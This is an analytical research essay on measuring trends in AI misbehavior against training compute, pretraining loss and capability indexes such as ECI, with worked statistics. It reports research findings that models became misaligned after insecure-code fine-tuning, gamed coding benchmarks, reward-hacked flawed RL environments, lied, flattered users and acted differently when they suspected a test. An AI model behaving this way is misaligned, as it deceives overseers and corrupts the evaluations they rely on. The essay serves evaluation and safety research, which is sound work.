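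In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested whether larger models are easier to corrupt. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o and 12 open models on either insecure or secure code, then compared how the two versions of each model completed 240 sentences on subjects such as deception and power. Among the open models, only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 became consistently more misaligned from the insecure code. The effect correlated with parameter count (*r* = 0.67, *p* = 0.012), and more strongly when the training data was medical (*r* = 0.90). An earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters found a statistically insignificant trend in the opposite direction, so the effect may appear only in very large models.

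But models can rank differently by parameter count than by training compute. Schreiber and Goldstein counted all the parameters of mixture-of-experts models. Using only the parameters active for each token, the 6*ND* formula gives about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Llama 3.1 70B, 5 × 10²⁴ for Qwen3-235B and 3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.1, which is the reverse of their order by total parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the largest effect but took the least compute of the three, while Llama was affected in only one of two repeats. Post-training also matters, since the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 is the same size but was affected in only one repeat. The misalignment also depended on how long the extra training lasted. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps, before it showed any significant misalignment.

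### The 10²⁶ disclosure

Most frontier developers keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, but Anthropic partly disclosed its own in 2026. On 4 December, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some considerably less, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier of capability. The figure covers post-training and RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

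The disclosure showed how wrong outside estimates can be. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, recalled estimating that the initial training of the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov now thinks that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than 10²⁶, which would mean an error of at least half a unit on the axis. Nesov also suspects that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10²⁶, which is consistent with McCandlish's statement because it covers only "most" models.

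Kaplan went further, arguing that better algorithms have contributed so much that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research. The developer would still need compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. So a company's total compute can grow very quickly while the compute used to train any one model hardly grows.

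California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold for frontier models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering such thresholds to 10²⁵. McCandlish's statement gives only an upper limit for an unspecified majority of models, so plotting them all at 10²⁶ would be a mistake.

### What bunching does to a slope

If frontier models bunch together on the compute axis, their slope becomes very hard to estimate. Its standard error is

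σ / √Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

where σ is the typical scatter around the line and the sum measures how widely the models spread along the axis. Suppose an analyst has ten models whose log-odds of misbehavior scatter by 0.5. If their compute runs evenly from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP, the standard error is about 0.17 per tenfold increase. If it runs only from 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, the standard error is about 1, which is larger than the rise in lying across the whole Qwen2.5 family per tenfold increase.

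Random errors in the compute estimates make this worse, because errors along the horizontal axis flatten a fitted line. If the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, a line fitted to the widely spread models still has about 92% of the true slope on average, but one fitted to the bunched models has only about a quarter of it. An analyst could easily conclude from the bunched models that compute has no effect, when those data can't show whether it does.

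Bunching can also produce implausibly steep lines. Suppose a developer trains one model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the next with 10²⁶, and better post-training lowers the log-odds of misbehavior by 1. On the line through these two points, the log-odds fall by about 10 for each tenfold increase in compute, which means the odds of misbehavior shrink by a factor of about 30,000. If the second model had used slightly less compute than the first, the same improvement could have appeared as an equally steep rise in misbehavior with compute.

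Training compute remains a useful axis for open-weight families like Qwen2.5. The Qwen2.5 models span more than two orders of magnitude in compute, and outsiders can estimate each model's compute from published figures.

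## Plotting against effective compute or pretraining loss

Training compute doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms, which make models more capable for the same number of operations. Effective compute and pretraining loss both do. Analysts have to estimate the multiplier that converts training compute to effective compute, but a developer can measure pretraining loss directly on text the model has never seen.

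### Compute times algorithms

Effective compute is a product:

*E* = *A* × *C*

Here *C* is training compute and *A* is the algorithmic multiplier, which is how many times as much compute an older reference recipe would need to produce an equally strong model. The reference recipe therefore has *A* = 1.

Suppose a developer trains one model in 2024 and another in 2026, each with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both models have the same horizontal position on a plot against compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, *A* reaches about 12 after two years, so the second model's effective compute is about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With Epoch AI's estimate of a sixfold improvement each year, it would be 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the log-odds of misbehavior fell by 1 between the two models, the slope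 per tenfold increase in effective compute is −0.92 using the first estimate and −0.64 using the second.

An error in the yearly rate for *A* is worse than ordinary uncertainty about a model's compute. Random errors partly cancel when the plot has many models, but a wrong rate stretches or shrinks the whole axis, and adding models doesn't correct it.

Multiplying *A* by *C* also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues tested a consequence of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, whose members share a recipe but differ in size. They plotted the logarithm of time horizon (mostly inferred from benchmark scores) against the logarithm of compute, and gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. A single shared slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation. The share rose to 95% when they replaced each model's compute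 with the amount a well-balanced run would have needed to reach the same loss. Loss therefore seems to track ability slightly better than raw compute does among models that share a recipe. However, two families are not much evidence, and the line flattened somewhat at the top.

### Equally strong in what sense?

The value of *A* depends on what "equally strong" means, which could be having the same loss or the same benchmark scores. Suppose the new model used 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old recipe would need 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match its loss and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match its benchmark scores, *A* is 5 when measured by loss and 20 when measured by benchmark scores.

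Matching models by loss and matching them by performance give different answers mainly because post-training raises benchmark scores without changing the base model's loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on AECI, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. Matching by loss therefore gives them about the same effective compute, while matching by performance gives o1 much more. Training data can have a similar effect, since extra mathematics may raise test scores a lot but barely improve the prediction of ordinary web text.

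For a misbehavior plot, I would match by loss if the question is about pretraining.

Matching models by benchmark scores turns effective compute into a capability index expressed in FLOP. It then has all the problems of such an index and also requires converting scores to FLOP.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy called for new tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. In June 2024, Anthropic said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than Claude 3 Opus but had not reached the 4x threshold. Outsiders could not check the threshold claim because Anthropic had not published a detailed method for measuring effective compute.

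机器之心 lists the loss figures from Kaplan's article, which now allow a rough estimate of the increase in effective compute. Claude 3 Opus had a loss of 0.295 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.279. If loss is proportional to effective compute raised to the power −0.05, which is close to older published results, effective compute grew threefold. With a power of −0.04, it grew fourfold, and the rule would have applied. The trigger, which Anthropic has since dropped, was thus very sensitive to an exponent that outsiders didn't have.

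### Measuring loss directly

To measure pretraining loss, a developer runs the base model on held-out text and records the probability *p* it gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity and loss are the same quantity. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, or about as much uncertainty as a coin toss at every token.

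Better models have lower loss, so they appear further left on a standard loss axis. A curve that rises to the right therefore shows misbehavior falling as models improve. Reversing the axis, so that loss decreases from left to right, avoids confusion.

Loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 225. Another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.10, for a total of 220. The second model predicts the passage slightly better, although its loss per token is higher. Dividing each total by the number of characters in the passage makes the two models comparable.

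Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data in their own units, so readers can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights. A misbehavior plot therefore needs a separate line for each company's models until someone measures their loss on the same text.

Despite these complications, Kaplan considers loss a far better guide to a model's ability than total training compute. Loss also suits misbehavior trends in particular, because a developer can measure it before post-training, so later safety work can't change the model's position on the axis. If the axis is based on benchmarks, safety work that reduces the model's ability can change its position.

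### Pachocki's case for a shared yardstick

OpenAI published its loss curve on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a huge amount of data. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a particular milestone.

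Part of the argument for loss is practical, since one number reflects a broad range of abilities and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks do. It might also help researchers anticipate new abilities before anyone has a test for them. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

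Pachocki also concedes four limits, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- Loss is hard to compare across companies.
- A loss value isn't tied to a test result that anyone could act on.
- Loss misses advances outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low it can go.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a third party could easily fix the first problem by building a shared dataset.

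The second limit is more serious for forecasts of misbehavior. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. If people could not predict capabilities from loss, they have even less reason to be confident about predicting behavior, which post-training deliberately changes.

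### The bend in OpenAI's curve

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on the same held-out data from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted a line with one bend to these losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The internal model, from November, had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

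According to 机器之心, METR estimates that loss began falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster but finds no comparable acceleration in ECI. A given drop in loss therefore now corresponds to a smaller gain in capability. If the best ECI score rose throughout at Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year, a 0.01 drop in loss corresponded to about 6 ECI points before the acceleration and about 0.9 points after it.

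A misbehavior trend can't be straight on both axes across such a bend. If misbehavior follows capability, its slope per unit of loss fell to about a seventh of its earlier value in early 2026. If it follows loss, it should have started changing about seven times as fast per year. Forecasts also depend heavily on whether they use the pace from before or after the bend. Starting from its internal model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new pace and in almost a year and a half at the old one.

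Models also bunch together on the loss axis. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they were released almost three years apart. On a loss plot, most of OpenAI's models from those years would form a narrow column, and the slope would depend almost entirely on the models of 2026.

The bend may partly be an artifact. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern, and OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that an artifact explains the shape but mentions a possible problem with GPT-4o's new tokenizer. If the tokenizer produces fewer, harder tokens, it would hide some of the earlier progress and make the later progress look more sudden.

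Anthropic's curve bends less than OpenAI's. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279, or about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Fable 5.2 in November, it fell from 0.250 to 0.237, or about 0.022 a year. Replacing Fable 5.2 with Anthropic's best internal model of November, at 0.225, roughly doubles the recent rate. Even then, the speed-up is much smaller than OpenAI's, so an analyst shouldn't apply OpenAI's bend to other developers.

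### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. The objections also apply, to different degrees, to using loss as the horizontal axis of a misbehavior plot.

The most damaging objection to using loss is that it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning (RL) adds. Low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with high loss can be capable too. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Behavior can also change while loss stays the same. Among the misbehaving models that worried Leike in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1 and o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o. A plot against loss would show these changes in behavior as vertical scatter.

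Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by training for something other than predicting the next token. This would cost a company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. To lower its capability score, the company would have to make its product worse or lie. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that gives the letter Z zero probability would never output it and would have infinite loss on any text containing it, but could still be extremely capable.

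Companies have little reason to cheat when there is no limit, but they can make the same changes innocently, and those changes would still shift a model along the axis. Analysts who compare models with different training objectives should be suspicious of small differences in loss.

The third objection concerns behavior. If developers could not improve pretraining, they would probably apply heavier RL to smaller base models, and Kaplan thinks this could cause more misalignment. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments. According to 凤凰网, the company has evidence that flawed environments, which can reward cheating, contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, two equally capable models could behave differently depending on how much of their capability came from RL. Pretraining loss at least separates the contribution of pretraining from that of RL, which a capability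 score cannot do.

If the measured rate of misbehavior falls as pretraining loss falls, part of the drop could come from worse detection. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, as 机器之心 explains, which would make misbehavior harder to see for anyone who relies on the written reasoning. Kaplan accepts that this risk is real but expects the models that monitor other models to improve along with pretraining.

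### How much ability changes at fixed loss

Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, put a number on what loss misses. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text newer than any model's training data, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

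ECI = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

The fit explains 90% of the variation in ECI. At a fixed loss, ECI rises by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The rise at fixed loss is 52% of that rate, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

Two open-weight models with the same loss, released 18 months apart, would typically differ by about 10 ECI points. If a plot of misbehavior against loss mixes release years, its trend therefore includes a change in capability that loss does not capture. An analyst can reduce this problem by adding release date to the statistical model of misbehavior, as Ivanov did for ECI, but only if loss and date are not too strongly correlated in the sample.

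Ivanov got similar results with code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve is misleading because it uses code. Individual datasets agreed less well than the mixes, so a plot should use several datasets.

Ivanov is unsure whether the 52% applies to the leading closed models. The figure could also change under a limit on loss, because companies would then put more effort into post-training. Larsen and colleagues think it's plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still think a limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing AI development, partly because companies could keep discovering better algorithms and use them all at once when the limit ended.

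### Four Claude models

The most direct evidence on pretraining and behavior comes from the four Claude models that went through post-training together. The table adds their pretraining losses to their audit scores where Anthropic has published them, with the weakest base model first:

| Model | Misalignment score (lower is better) | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 | – |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 | – |
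| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 | 0.237 |

If the best possible grade is 1, as in Anthropic's April audit, the distance from a perfect score shrank by about a quarter, from 2.19 to 1.67. Four unrelated scores would fall in this order one time in 24, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though four models are too few to rule it out. Kaplan attributes the pattern to better generalization from alignment training and says that earlier Claude generations also showed it.

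Between the last two models, the score fell by 0.12 while loss fell by 0.006, which gives a crude slope of 0.2 for every 0.01 of loss. If that trend continued, Anthropic's internal model with a loss of 0.225 would score about 2.43. Two points are a weak basis for a forecast, but Anthropic could easily check this one.

Adding an older model could reverse the slope. Mythos Preview had a loss of 0.250 and scored about 1.4 in April, so a line from it to Opus 5.5 would show misbehavior nearly doubling as loss fell. Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model to that date. The scores must come from different audit versions or grading methods. By September, Anthropic had broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents.

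Even within the group of four, something other than pretraining loss may explain the audit results. The models with stronger pretraining are also larger and probably more capable after post-training (Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 on AECI and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4). The results would show an equally clean trend if plotted against size or capability. The models may also have received different amounts of RL, even though they went through the process together.

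Test awareness is the other major caveat. According to cheema, Anthropic measures it by having an investigator with access to the model's internal states review each audit transcript, and a judge grade the evidence from 1 to 10. A grade of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts with such grades was 7 percentage points higher for Mythos 5.2, Fable's counterpart, than for Opus 5.5. Anthropic did not report whether awareness improved or worsened behavior, or by how much.

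For the 7-percentage-point rise in awareness to explain the whole improvement of 0.12 from Opus to Fable, awareness would have to improve the grade of each affected transcript by roughly 1.7 points, which is possible on a ten-point scale. With the same effect per transcript, awareness would have to rise by about 18 percentage points to explain the larger improvement from Sonnet to Opus.

Outside the audit, peralice found that Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed coding benchmark that was not built as a honeypot. A good score on staged tests may therefore be weaker evidence of how Fable behaves in ordinary work than it would be for a model less prone to suspect a test. Suppressing test awareness in all four models, as Anthropic has done with earlier models, would show whether those with stronger pretraining still behave better when they don't suspect a test.

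## Plotting against a composite capability index

A composite capability index, unlike pretraining loss, measures the finished model, so it reflects gains from reinforcement learning (RL) and the rest of post-training. Most indexes are computed from benchmark scores, though some use people's votes instead.

### Building an index

One method is principal component analysis. An analyst makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then takes three steps:

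1. Standardize each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, benchmarks with widely spread scores would dominate the result.
2. Find the direction of greatest variation, which is the set of benchmark weights that makes the weighted totals differ most from model to model. The squares of the weights must sum to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always win.
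3. Project each model onto that direction by multiplying its standardized scores by the weights and adding them up.

A model's score on the first principal component, or PC-1, is the weighted sum of its standardized benchmark scores. If 12 benchmarks have equal weights, each weight is 1/√12, or about 0.29. A model that is one standard deviation above average on every benchmark then scores 12 × 0.29, or about 3.5, and an average model scores 0.

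In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) computed PC-1, the first principal component of models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. PC-1 captured 70.8% of the variation in benchmark scores among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58 on PC-1, and Llama-2 7B scored −1.86.

PC-1 has two practical drawbacks. Its zero point is the average of whichever models are in the table, so adding ten strong models lowers every other model's score. It also needs a complete table, and few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* had to fill the gaps with estimates from similar models.

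The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the need for a complete table. Epoch AI assumes that a model *m* with capability *C* scores on a benchmark *b* as follows:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

*D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. This is the logistic curve that test designers use for single test items, but Epoch AI applies it to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI fits every *C*, *D* and α together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than 20% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

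The fit doesn't determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving every α. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one ECI point a twentieth of the gap between those two models. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.2, the formula predicts scores of 12% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 88% for GPT-5.

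Elo ratings, which come from chess, use head-to-head contests. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The ratings *S* of models A and B then predict the votes:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*S*_B − *S*_A)/400))

An Elo lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The Elo formula has nearly the same form as the ECI formula, with an opponent in place of a benchmark, and the two measures rank models similarly. *Frontier Lag* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.934 between them across 53 models.

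### The case for an index

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a base model, so pretraining compute and loss can't separate them, but R1 lied less in the MASK tests. R1 scores 138 and V3 scores 132 on Epoch AI's capability index (ECI), so on an ECI plot the difference in lying is part of the trend instead of unexplained scatter. The plot lets an analyst examine whether capability caused the difference, though two models aren't enough to establish that it did.

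An index needs only test results, so it also works for closed models whose developers publish nothing about training. Epoch AI accepts any model with at least four results. An index can therefore put models from different companies and years on one axis, even when the years are so far apart that no single benchmark could separate the models at both ends.

Benchmarks mostly agree about which models are better, so a single number is a reasonable summary of them. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, and 0.68 between pairs from different fields, such as mathematics and coding. Some of this agreement comes from comparing very old models with very new ones, which almost any test would rank the same way. ECI is also a better guide than most single benchmarks to results outside its own data. Epoch AI found that it explains 85% of the variation in the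 logarithm of METR's time horizons, while the typical single benchmark explains 62%.

### Are more capable models better aligned?

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), Barak claims that alignment improves along this axis, with more capable models better aligned, but not by enough for the higher stakes. Barak sees the improvement on several measures, including compliance with the developer's written specification, and lists dishonesty, reward hacking and vulnerability to attack among the unsolved problems. The graphs are "fake" because they show Barak's impressions rather than data.

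The first half of Barak's claim needs evidence about the slope of misbehavior against capability, while the second also needs evidence about how fast harm per case grows. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests multiplying the misbehavior rate by a harm that grows by a constant factor over time, and the same method works with capability on the axis. If harm per case doubled every 10 index points, the misbehavior rate would have to halve over the same interval to keep expected harm constant. If the rate fell by only 30%, expected harm would rise by 40%. The doubling is hypothetical, and without a measured growth rate the second half of the claim remains a judgment.

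The evidence from 2024 pointed against the first half. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues examined whether developers could pass off capability gains as safety gains. They computed the Spearman correlation between PC-1 and scores on many safety tests for 26 chat models, reversing some scores so that higher always meant safer. They also computed the scores' correlation with training compute for the 21 models whose compute they could find or estimate.

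| Test | What it covers | Correlation with PC-1 | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ruthless choices in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Relying on stereotypes when the text doesn't settle the answer | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | +82.2% | +81.6% |

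More capable models knew more about ethics but scored worse on all three tests of behavior. These models predate reasoning models and much of today's alignment training, so the directions of these correlations are weak evidence about current systems. Newer generations have mostly been less sycophantic than the ones they replaced.

The table also compares two horizontal axes directly, which is rare. For sycophancy and ETHICS, the choice of axis makes almost no difference. MACHIAVELLI and BBQ have weaker correlations with compute, but the compute column leaves out five models, and with 21 models a correlation of −31.6% has a 95% interval of roughly −66% to +15%. A large difference would have been surprising, because the models of that time fell in much the same order on compute and PC-1 (the correlation between the two was 96.5% for base models). The two axes will probably agree less closely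 now that RL can raise capability so much without more pretraining.

Newer studies across many developers find little relation between capability and behavior. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and Elo rating. Claude Sonnet 4 was much less inclined to misbehave than most of the models rated above it. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between capability and scores on misalignment tests was moderate among the original 21 models, at 0.45 in size, but only 0.07 among 19 models added later. Within single companies, it averaged close to zero. The developer mattered more than capability, accounting for about a third of the variation in rank that remained after adjusting for capability on one safety measure and more than half on another.

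These results don't refute Barak's claim. A plot that mixes companies can look flat even when each company's models improve from one generation to the next, if the companies start from very different levels. The near-zero correlations within companies are harder to reconcile with the claim, though some rest on as few as four models. The choice of safety test also matters. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) audited 56 benchmarks and found that, among tests with the same stated subject, capability tests rank models consistently and safety tests do not. One capability index can therefore represent many capability tests fairly well, but no safety test can stand in for the others, so an analyst should draw a separate plot for each kind of misbehavior.

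### When the safety test measures ability

Scores on the ETHICS benchmark correlate with PC-1 about as strongly as ordinary capability tests correlate with one another. The benchmark tests whether a model can recognize what people consider wrong, which is itself a capability. A plot of ETHICS scores against PC-1 therefore mostly compares one measure of ability with another, and its slope provides almost no information about how models choose to act.

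Most safety tests are only partly circular in this way. We can write a safety score as

*s* = λ*C* + *u*

where *C* is capability, λ is how much the test rewards ability, and *u* is the model's actual tendency to behave well. The slope of *s* against *C* is then λ plus the slope of *u* against *C*. An analyst who sees a slope of 0.5 can't tell whether behavior improves with capability or the test simply rewards ability.

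Small changes to a test can greatly alter λ. Ren and colleagues show this with calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score correlated 95.5% with accuracy, but a measure based on the calibration error alone correlated only 20.1%. On the BBQ bias test, the correlation with PC-1 is −37.3% when the text doesn't settle the answer, but +76.8% when BBQ supplies the missing facts and the question becomes one of reading comprehension.

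Ren and colleagues treat a high correlation as a sign that a test probably measures capability. The warning is sensible but not conclusive, because if Barak is right that capable models behave better, a perfect test of behavior would also correlate strongly with capability. It is better to check why models fail the test. If some fail because they misunderstood the situation or didn't know a fact, the analyst can measure that knowledge separately and count only the cases where the model had it, much as MASK measures a model's belief before counting a statement as a lie.

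The misbehavior being measured can also raise a model's score on the horizontal axis, which makes the comparison circular. Several of ECI's coding benchmarks run tests on the model's code. A model that games those tests gets a higher ECI score, so cheating moves it right as well as up on the plot and can make capability look like a cause of cheating. Sycophancy can similarly raise a model's Elo if voters like answers that flatter them. A careful analyst would recompute ECI without the benchmarks that resemble the misbehavior test, using the code and data that Epoch AI publishes.

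Optimizing for benchmarks is a milder version of the problem. Epoch AI compared capability estimates from benchmarks that leading developers advertise with estimates from benchmarks they don't. Models looked a few months of progress better on the advertised benchmarks, but random splits of the benchmarks often gave gaps nearly as large. There is also some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, a plot that mixes open and closed models will place the open ones too far to the right and distort the slope of the trend.

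### Equal steps and equal gains

Epoch AI describes a ten-point rise as equally impressive, in theory, anywhere on ECI. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) explains that this spacing comes from the logistic curve. On that curve, moving from 50% to 88% takes about as much added capability as moving from 88% to 98%. If scores instead rose in a straight line until they reached 100%, the first move would take nearly four times as much added capability as the second. It is hard to tell from the data which shape is right, because straight lines predicted held-out scores about equally well when Epoch AI fitted them instead.

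The order of the models is much more reliable than the distances between them. Lewis finds a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI and a simple ranking of the models by ECI, so different spacing would leave the overall picture similar. But it could change the shape of a misbehavior trend. A line that looks straight on ECI might bend on an equally defensible scale, which would change the forecast for systems far beyond the data. One way to test how much a forecast depends on the spacing is to stretch the upper part of the scale by, say, 50%, refit, and see how much the forecast changes.

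New benchmarks can also widen the gaps between recent models' scores on the index. Lewis points out that many tests of mathematics, coding and multistep reasoning appeared from 2024 onward, just as developers began training reasoning models in these skills. The newer tests also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Part of ECI's speed-up in 2024 could therefore come from the tests. WeirdML, a benchmark that separates models less sharply, shows no speed-up. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, but if the explanation is right, ECI spreads recent models too far apart and makes any change in their misbehavior look too gradual per point.

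Two models with the same ECI can also have different skills. In Epoch AI's principal component analysis, the first component captured about half of the variation, and a smaller second component mostly separated Claude models from the rest. Claude models were better at agentic work, such as operating a computer, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics than expected from their general scores. Most misbehavior tests for agents depend on agentic skills, so a Claude model may behave on them like a model several points higher on the index. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the software index is probably the better axis for plotting cheating on coding tasks.

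### Scores that move

Epoch AI refits all ECI scores together when it adds data, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Between an earlier release of the index and a later one, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 144 to 146 and GPT-5 nano's from 139 to 141, both at their high reasoning settings. Scores from different releases can easily differ by 2 points for this reason alone, so an analyst should download all of them on the same day and record the date.

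GPT-4o and o1 are 15.5 points apart on Anthropic's AECI but about 12 points apart in the earlier ECI release, so a misbehavior slope per AECI point is not equivalent to a slope per ECI point.

Scores also depend on how much computation a model may use at run time. The earlier ECI release lists some models more than once, with different limits on how much they could reason before answering:

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
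|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 136.2 (none) | 139.2 (up to 64,000 tokens) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 138.1 (none) | 142.5 (up to 32,000 tokens) |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 (medium) | 149.6 (high) |

Reasoning raises Claude Sonnet 4.5's index score by 4.4 points, which is nearly four months of progress at the recent pace. If an analyst measures its misbehavior without reasoning but plots it at 142.5, its score with reasoning, the point will be too far to the right. The misbehavior test and the index should use the same settings, or at least similar ones.

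The effect is much larger for agents that work on long tasks. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested models with a wide range of token budgets. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of the institute's cybersecurity tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, extra computation soon stopped helping. The researchers think it helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

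A fixed computation budget distorts a trend if it lowers some models' scores more than others', and AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computation. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the length of cybersecurity task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14, and the trend in that length over the past year became about 60% steeper. An axis based on small budgets therefore places recent models too close together. If misbehavior falls by the same amount each year, moving to the larger budget spreads that fall over 60% more capability and makes the slope per unit of capability about 38% shallower.

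AISI recommends reporting capability as a curve over budgets, but a curve doesn't fit on one axis. A practical compromise is to draw the misbehavior plot twice, once with capability measured at a low budget and once at a high budget, and see whether the conclusion holds on both.

### Measurement error flattens the slope

Even with fixed settings, an index score is only an estimate. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and describe the noise in such combined scores as substantial. As with compute estimates, random errors flatten the trend, because some models land too far to the right and others too far to the left, which spreads the same differences in misbehavior over a wider range. On average, the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by the attenuation factor

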